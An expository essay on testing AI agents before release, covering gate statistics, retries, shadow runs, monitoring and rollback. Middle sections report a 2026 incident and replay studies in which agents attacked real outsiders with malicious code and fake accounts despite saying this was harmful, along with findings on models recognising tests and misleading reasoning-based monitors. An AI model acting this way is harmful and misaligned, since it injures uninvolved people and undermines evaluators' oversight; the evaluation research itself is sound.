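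The "power" column doesn't measure fault detection, because the experiment included no deliberate regressions. The pass rate stayed at 100%, so tests of the pass rate correctly found no change. The paper says the fingerprints detected subtle shifts in behaviour, but it doesn't identify a change to the agent that could have caused them. If nothing had changed, 0.86 would be a false alarm rate. The figures also vary within the paper, which gives 0.79 and 0.80 elsewhere for the fingerprints and 0.98 for the full system.

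The 100% saving can't apply to a new version, because no saved trajectories of it exist yet. According to the paper's own theoretical section, only the old version's trials can come from storage. The trials were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours. Experiments with deliberate faults were still in preparation.

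*AgentAssay* is therefore a useful collection of established methods, with weak evidence that its new one, the fingerprint, catches faults.

### Testing the gate itself

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested its gate with deliberate faults, using 60 cases from each of two sets of support tickets. Removing key safety instructions from the prompt lowered compliance with policy by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked both versions. It also blocked a milder change that lowered compliance by 8 points on one set and 2 on the other. Two points is about one case in 60, and a gate that blocks a version over one case may often block unchanged versions too.

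*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) measures both kinds of error, using logs from a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users. Ren and Ahn randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times and used the gate to compare the halves on seven measures. Every alarm was false because all the users had used the same agent.

A test that treated each turn of conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. If the seven measures were independent, testing them all at once would explain false alarms in only about 28% of the splits. The rest came mostly from correlation between turns by the same user, since a few heavy users could shift a whole measure. Ren and Ahn then used a test that kept each user's turns together, and set its limits using half of the splits. On the other half, its false alarm rate was 4.5%.

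They also added faults to the logs of one half, for example by blanking out answers. The rate of failed turns had to rise by at least 3.2 percentage points, from 3.6% to 6.8%, for the corrected gate to catch the rise 80% of the time. For users having to repeat a request, the rise had to be at least 18.1 points. They conclude that the gate catches only large regressions at the agent's current traffic.

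A team can do the same with an offline suite. If it has 20 saved trials of each task from one version, it can split them thousands of times into two groups of ten and count the false alarms, without any new runs. To measure power, it can delete an important instruction from the prompt and run the agent again.

### Retrying failed tests

Google's remedy for flaky tests, counting a test as passed if any of several attempts passes, solves the problem of the 200 tests. If the agent passes each test 99% of the time and gets up to three attempts, the whole suite passes 99.98% of the time. But the gate also becomes much worse at catching regressions:

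| Success rate on each test | Test passes within three attempts | All 200 tests pass, one attempt each | All 200 tests pass, up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9999% | 13% | 99.98% |
| 95% | 99.99% | Below 0.01% | 98% |
| 90% | 99.9% | Below 0.01% | 82% |
| 70% | 97.3% | Below 0.01% | 0.4% |

A version that fails one customer in ten would pass this gate 82% of the time. Retries also shrink the difference between versions. Success rates of 95% and 90% become 99.99% and 99.9%, and telling the versions apart would take about 11,500 tests per version instead of 432.

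Real agents fail some tasks every time, so retries help them less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Five attempts raised the success rate of Bjarnason and colleagues' strongest agent from 63.5% to 76.2%, compared with 99% under that assumption. Retries therefore hide occasional failures, such as a regression that makes the agent skip the identity check in one conversation out of ten, much more than consistent ones.

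Rerunning the whole gate until it passes has a similar effect. A gate with 80% power misses a regression 20% of the time, but if the team allows three attempts, the chance that a worse version gets through rises to 49%.

Retries are still reasonable after infrastructure errors if the team decided in advance which errors qualify. When the agent fails, the team can run a fixed number of new trials of that task on both versions and count every result. The extra trials then measure how often the agent fails, instead of giving it more chances to pass.

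## Does passing the gate predict behaviour in use?

Even a precise score predicts behaviour in use poorly if customers ask for things the suite doesn't contain. If one in ten new versions of the refund agent has a serious fault, and the gate catches 80% of the faulty versions while blocking 5% of the sound ones, then 20 faulty versions and 855 sound ones pass out of every 1,000 tested. A version that passes therefore has a 2.3% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before testing.

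This assumes that the suite could expose every fault, given enough trials. If half of the faults appear only in situations that the suite leaves out, 60 faulty versions pass, and the chance that a passing version is faulty is 6.6%. Running enough trials to catch every fault the suite does cover would lower that chance only to 5.5%.

To learn how well passing the gate predicts a real agent's behaviour in use, a team has to compare gate results with what happens after release. This is difficult because blocked versions never reach customers, so they have no post-release results to compare. The versions that pass tend to have similar scores, and chance can easily hide any link between those scores and later incidents.

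Three studies of release gates don't show how often a version that passes goes on to fail real users. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* followed an agent that had no outside customers, and *LLM Readiness Harness* and *AGO AI Quality Gate* tested gates on deliberate or simulated faults.

Two of the five standards in *Automated Self-Testing* came from observing users. The team set the 15-second limit because staff who tried the agent tended to give up on slower answers. It required sources in 80% of the answers that needed them because users expected sources for at least four in five such claims. The team based the standard for task success on the agent's own record of completing about 92% to 95% of its tasks, and set the minimum at 80% to leave a margin. Meeting that minimum shows that the agent hasn't become much worse, but it doesn't show that customers would accept an agent that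 fails one task in five.

A suite can also underrate a new version. Anthropic describes how Qodo, a code review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built tests in which the model works as an agent.

### How a pass can mislead

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Such a suite stays close to what users do but covers only what has already gone wrong. For example, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether agents plant malicious code in other people's software projects. The researchers built it after agents had attacked real projects.

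Developers also tune an agent to a suite they run often. If they try 20 equally good wordings of the agent's instructions, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points (the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured), the best score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The apparent gain will disappear on new trials. Tuning to the particular tasks adds a further error that new trials of the same tasks won't reveal, which is why Song keeps some cases hidden from developers.

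One-sided suites make passing the gate a worse predictor of behaviour in use. If every test question needs a web search, the best-scoring agent may be one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem when they built web search tests for Claude's chat service. They added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, and needed many rounds of changes to both the instructions and the tests to get the balance right.

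An agent can also score well without doing the task properly. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the seven highest-scoring runs all broke the rules about data, so a gate that promoted the run with the best score would have selected one that broke them.

Sometimes the test result was sound but conditions changed afterwards, as when YouTube's new defences against bots broke a working downloader. Similarly, any scores from testing GPT-6 Sol on images on its first day were out of date once OpenAI had repaired it. AWS warns that a company that measures quality only at release will miss such changes, and that old test data can keep producing good scores while new kinds of failure go unnoticed.

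### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents a security challenge in which they had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden string. UK AISI left internet access on and some safety filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project of a real developer who had nothing to do with the test, and made fake accounts to press for the code's approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

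The institute then replayed the situation offline to see what would make an agent stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the procedure:

1. They went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In place of the full trajectory, they used a summary of the work so far, which harnesses often write when a context grows too long.
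2. They corrected misleading wording in the summary, such as "personas" for real people. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the account was older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people.
3. A model resumed the task from the summary, with a limit of 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced every tool result, using information from the original run where it could.
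4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether attacking would harm a real person.

The challenge, the starting point and the simulator stayed the same, while the number of clarifications and the model that resumed the task varied. Each of the ten models made 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels from 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two. In 42% of all the runs, the agent continued the attack, meaning that it completed a harmful action, attempted one or prepared for one.

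The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of the 25 runs. The team then added a section to the summary stating that the accounts belonged to real outsiders and that the model must not attack them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% interval roughly 4% to 30%).

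Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the team asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent for the others.

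A release test that asks an agent what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for one that lets it act in a simulated environment. A test that only asks would have passed Mythos 5 in many situations where the model went on to attack.

### One hundred scenarios

A replay of one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges of the kind Souly and colleagues had developed. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the model could then stay within the permitted targets or attack outsiders.

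| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because it ran out of context before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs. The zeros are also uncertain. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 1%, but they may not be, because they consist of three runs of each of 100 scenarios.

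The results repeat well. In an earlier round, Souly and colleagues measured 29% for GPT-6 Astra, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Repeatable results can still predict behaviour outside the simulator poorly, but the original incident allows a rough comparison.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 live runs (21%). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made 35 of the 122 runs and was the only other model to take such actions, which leaves it with one such run (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

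The simulation put Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same order as the live runs, but its rates were two to three times as high. This is unsurprising because the scenarios began after repeated failure and the researchers wrote them to bring out this behaviour. The live count included any unauthorised action, while the simulated count included only attempts to deliver malicious code. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, and the researchers designed the simulation after the incident. The comparison is still some evidence that an offline suite can identify the riskier model, but it is also a reason not to treat the suite's percentages as forecasts.

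A single sentence in the instructions can also change how often an agent takes unauthorised actions. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unauthorised actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. If a suite always states the limits this clearly, it will underestimate how often the agent misbehaves for users who don't.

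### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. It may take risks it would otherwise avoid if it concludes that the people and computers around it are simulated, and the test then overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it concludes that somebody is checking its conduct.

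Suppose an agent recognises a test in a share r of trials. Its measured rate of violations is then:

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 5% of conversations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the gate will measure a violation rate of 0.5%. The agent then has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation, whereas it would have practically no chance if it couldn't recognise tests. Extra trials can't correct this bias because they only reduce random error.

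Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both kinds of recognition in the models' written reasoning. Statements that the tool results were fabricated appeared in 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and fewer than 10% of each other model's. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that the exercise was a test of its conduct. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered 45% of the time that its conduct was being tested. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often, and they were also the ones that rarely or never attacked.

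Nobody can yet separate the two explanations for that improvement. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't may not settle the matter, because the gap between 2% and 45% suggests that models may recognise a test without mentioning it. However, the question itself could also have prompted the idea.

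Anthropic also checks its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the company's audits, in which an investigator reads this activity with interpretability tools. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 32% of test conversations for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema objects, these figures do not show the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, and correcting a measured rate would require both.

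Models also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that this happens in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real, because Mythos 5 said the same about a real developer.

Better simulators give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator tools for details it often got wrong, such as the short codes that identify files. They also let the simulator replace a faulty result after the tested model spotted the fault. GPT-6 Astra still found a genuine bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. For an ordinary shop agent, the simplest way to make a test realistic is to use real requests.

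### Shadow runs and small releases

Because a shadow run uses real requests, it can include spelling mistakes, unusual products and combinations of problems that no test author thought of, and reflect the actual mix of easy and hard requests. Real requests also lack the artificial details that might show the agent it is being tested.

Shadow runs work less well for long conversations. If the new version asks for a postcode and the old one asks for an order number, the customer sees only the old version's question and replies with an order number. That reply doesn't answer the new version's question, so the rest of its conversation makes no sense. Blocking the new version's refunds creates a similar problem, because its later steps run without the changes those refunds would have made. Shadow runs are therefore most informative about the first few steps and about tools that only read data.

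Releasing the new version to a small share of customers removes both limits, but the agent will make some real mistakes. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 20 will harm about five customers on the first day, compared with 500 in a full release. A rarer fault that affects one request in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing on any given day. The shop would need about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or three days if it sent 10% of requests to the new version.

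If the shop assigns customers to the two versions at random, the small release is also an A/B test. The shop can then compare results that an offline suite can't measure, such as how many customers contact the shop again about the same order. Anthropic notes that such tests take days or weeks and often don't show why one version did better.

### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring continues after everyone has the new version, so it can catch changes in customers, tools and hosted models that happen long after a release passes the gate. It needs enough traffic to work. Even with more than a thousand users, Ren and Ahn's corrected test could catch only large regressions.

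Live conversations are also harder to grade, because a test task specifies the correct refund but someone has to work it out for a real request. AWS describes teams that continuously grade a sample of live conversations, and Anthropic recommends reading some transcripts every week. Complaints help too, but few users send them, and they tend to be about severe problems and seldom explain the cause.

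Network monitoring revealed the July incident, although nobody had written a test for the agents' behaviour. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. By XenoSpectrum's account, the agents' activity had started on 25 July, so detection took up to three days.

Monitors that rely on an agent's own reasoning are easier to mislead. According to an Anthropic analysis cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, one of the company's monitors would probably not have raised an alarm in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. For the shop, an alert on every refund without an identity match would be more dependable than a monitor that reads the agent's explanation.

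Rollback limits the damage once a person or an automatic alarm has noticed a problem. AWS recommends linking alarms to rollback, so that the system automatically restores the old version when live quality drops below a set level. Rollback can't recover money that the agent has already sent to the wrong account, and a team can't return to a hosted model that the supplier has retired.

### The reply from those who use offline gates

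Defenders of offline gates can accept nearly all of this. Anthropic calls automated tests the "first line of defense" and compares the whole set of checks to slices of Swiss cheese, because each check misses different faults. On this view, the gate exists to stop known, repeatable faults with little effort before they reach customers, and a pass doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

A blocked version is often easier to interpret than a passing one. If the refund agent fails the plain $60 refund in eight of ten trials, and the task and grader are sound, it will very probably fail customers who ask for the same thing. The shop does not need to experiment on those customers to find this out. Without the test, it would have to wait for complaints, reproduce the fault by hand and hope that the repair broke nothing else.

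"Necessary" is slightly too strong, however. Anthropic first developed its coding agent, Claude Code, by making quick changes based on feedback from staff and outside users, and added automated tests later. A small team whose users know the product is unfinished can do the same. The argument is much stronger for an agent that moves money or has many customers, because each fault found after release does more harm.

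The Swiss cheese argument also assumes that the checks don't all miss the same faults. If the gate and the monitor each miss 20% of faulty versions independently, only 4% get past both. If both use the same LLM judge and share its blind spot, as many as 20% do. A team gets more protection from a second check that works differently, such as comparing the payment records with the returns that arrived at the warehouse.

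The gate's defenders are right about what it was designed to do, but some teams rely on it for more. AWS lists stopping at deterministic unit tests and never trying the agent on real traffic as a common problem. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create "false confidence" when they don't match how people use the agent. A shop with a good gate but no checks after release would still learn about a new kind of failed refund from the affected customer.
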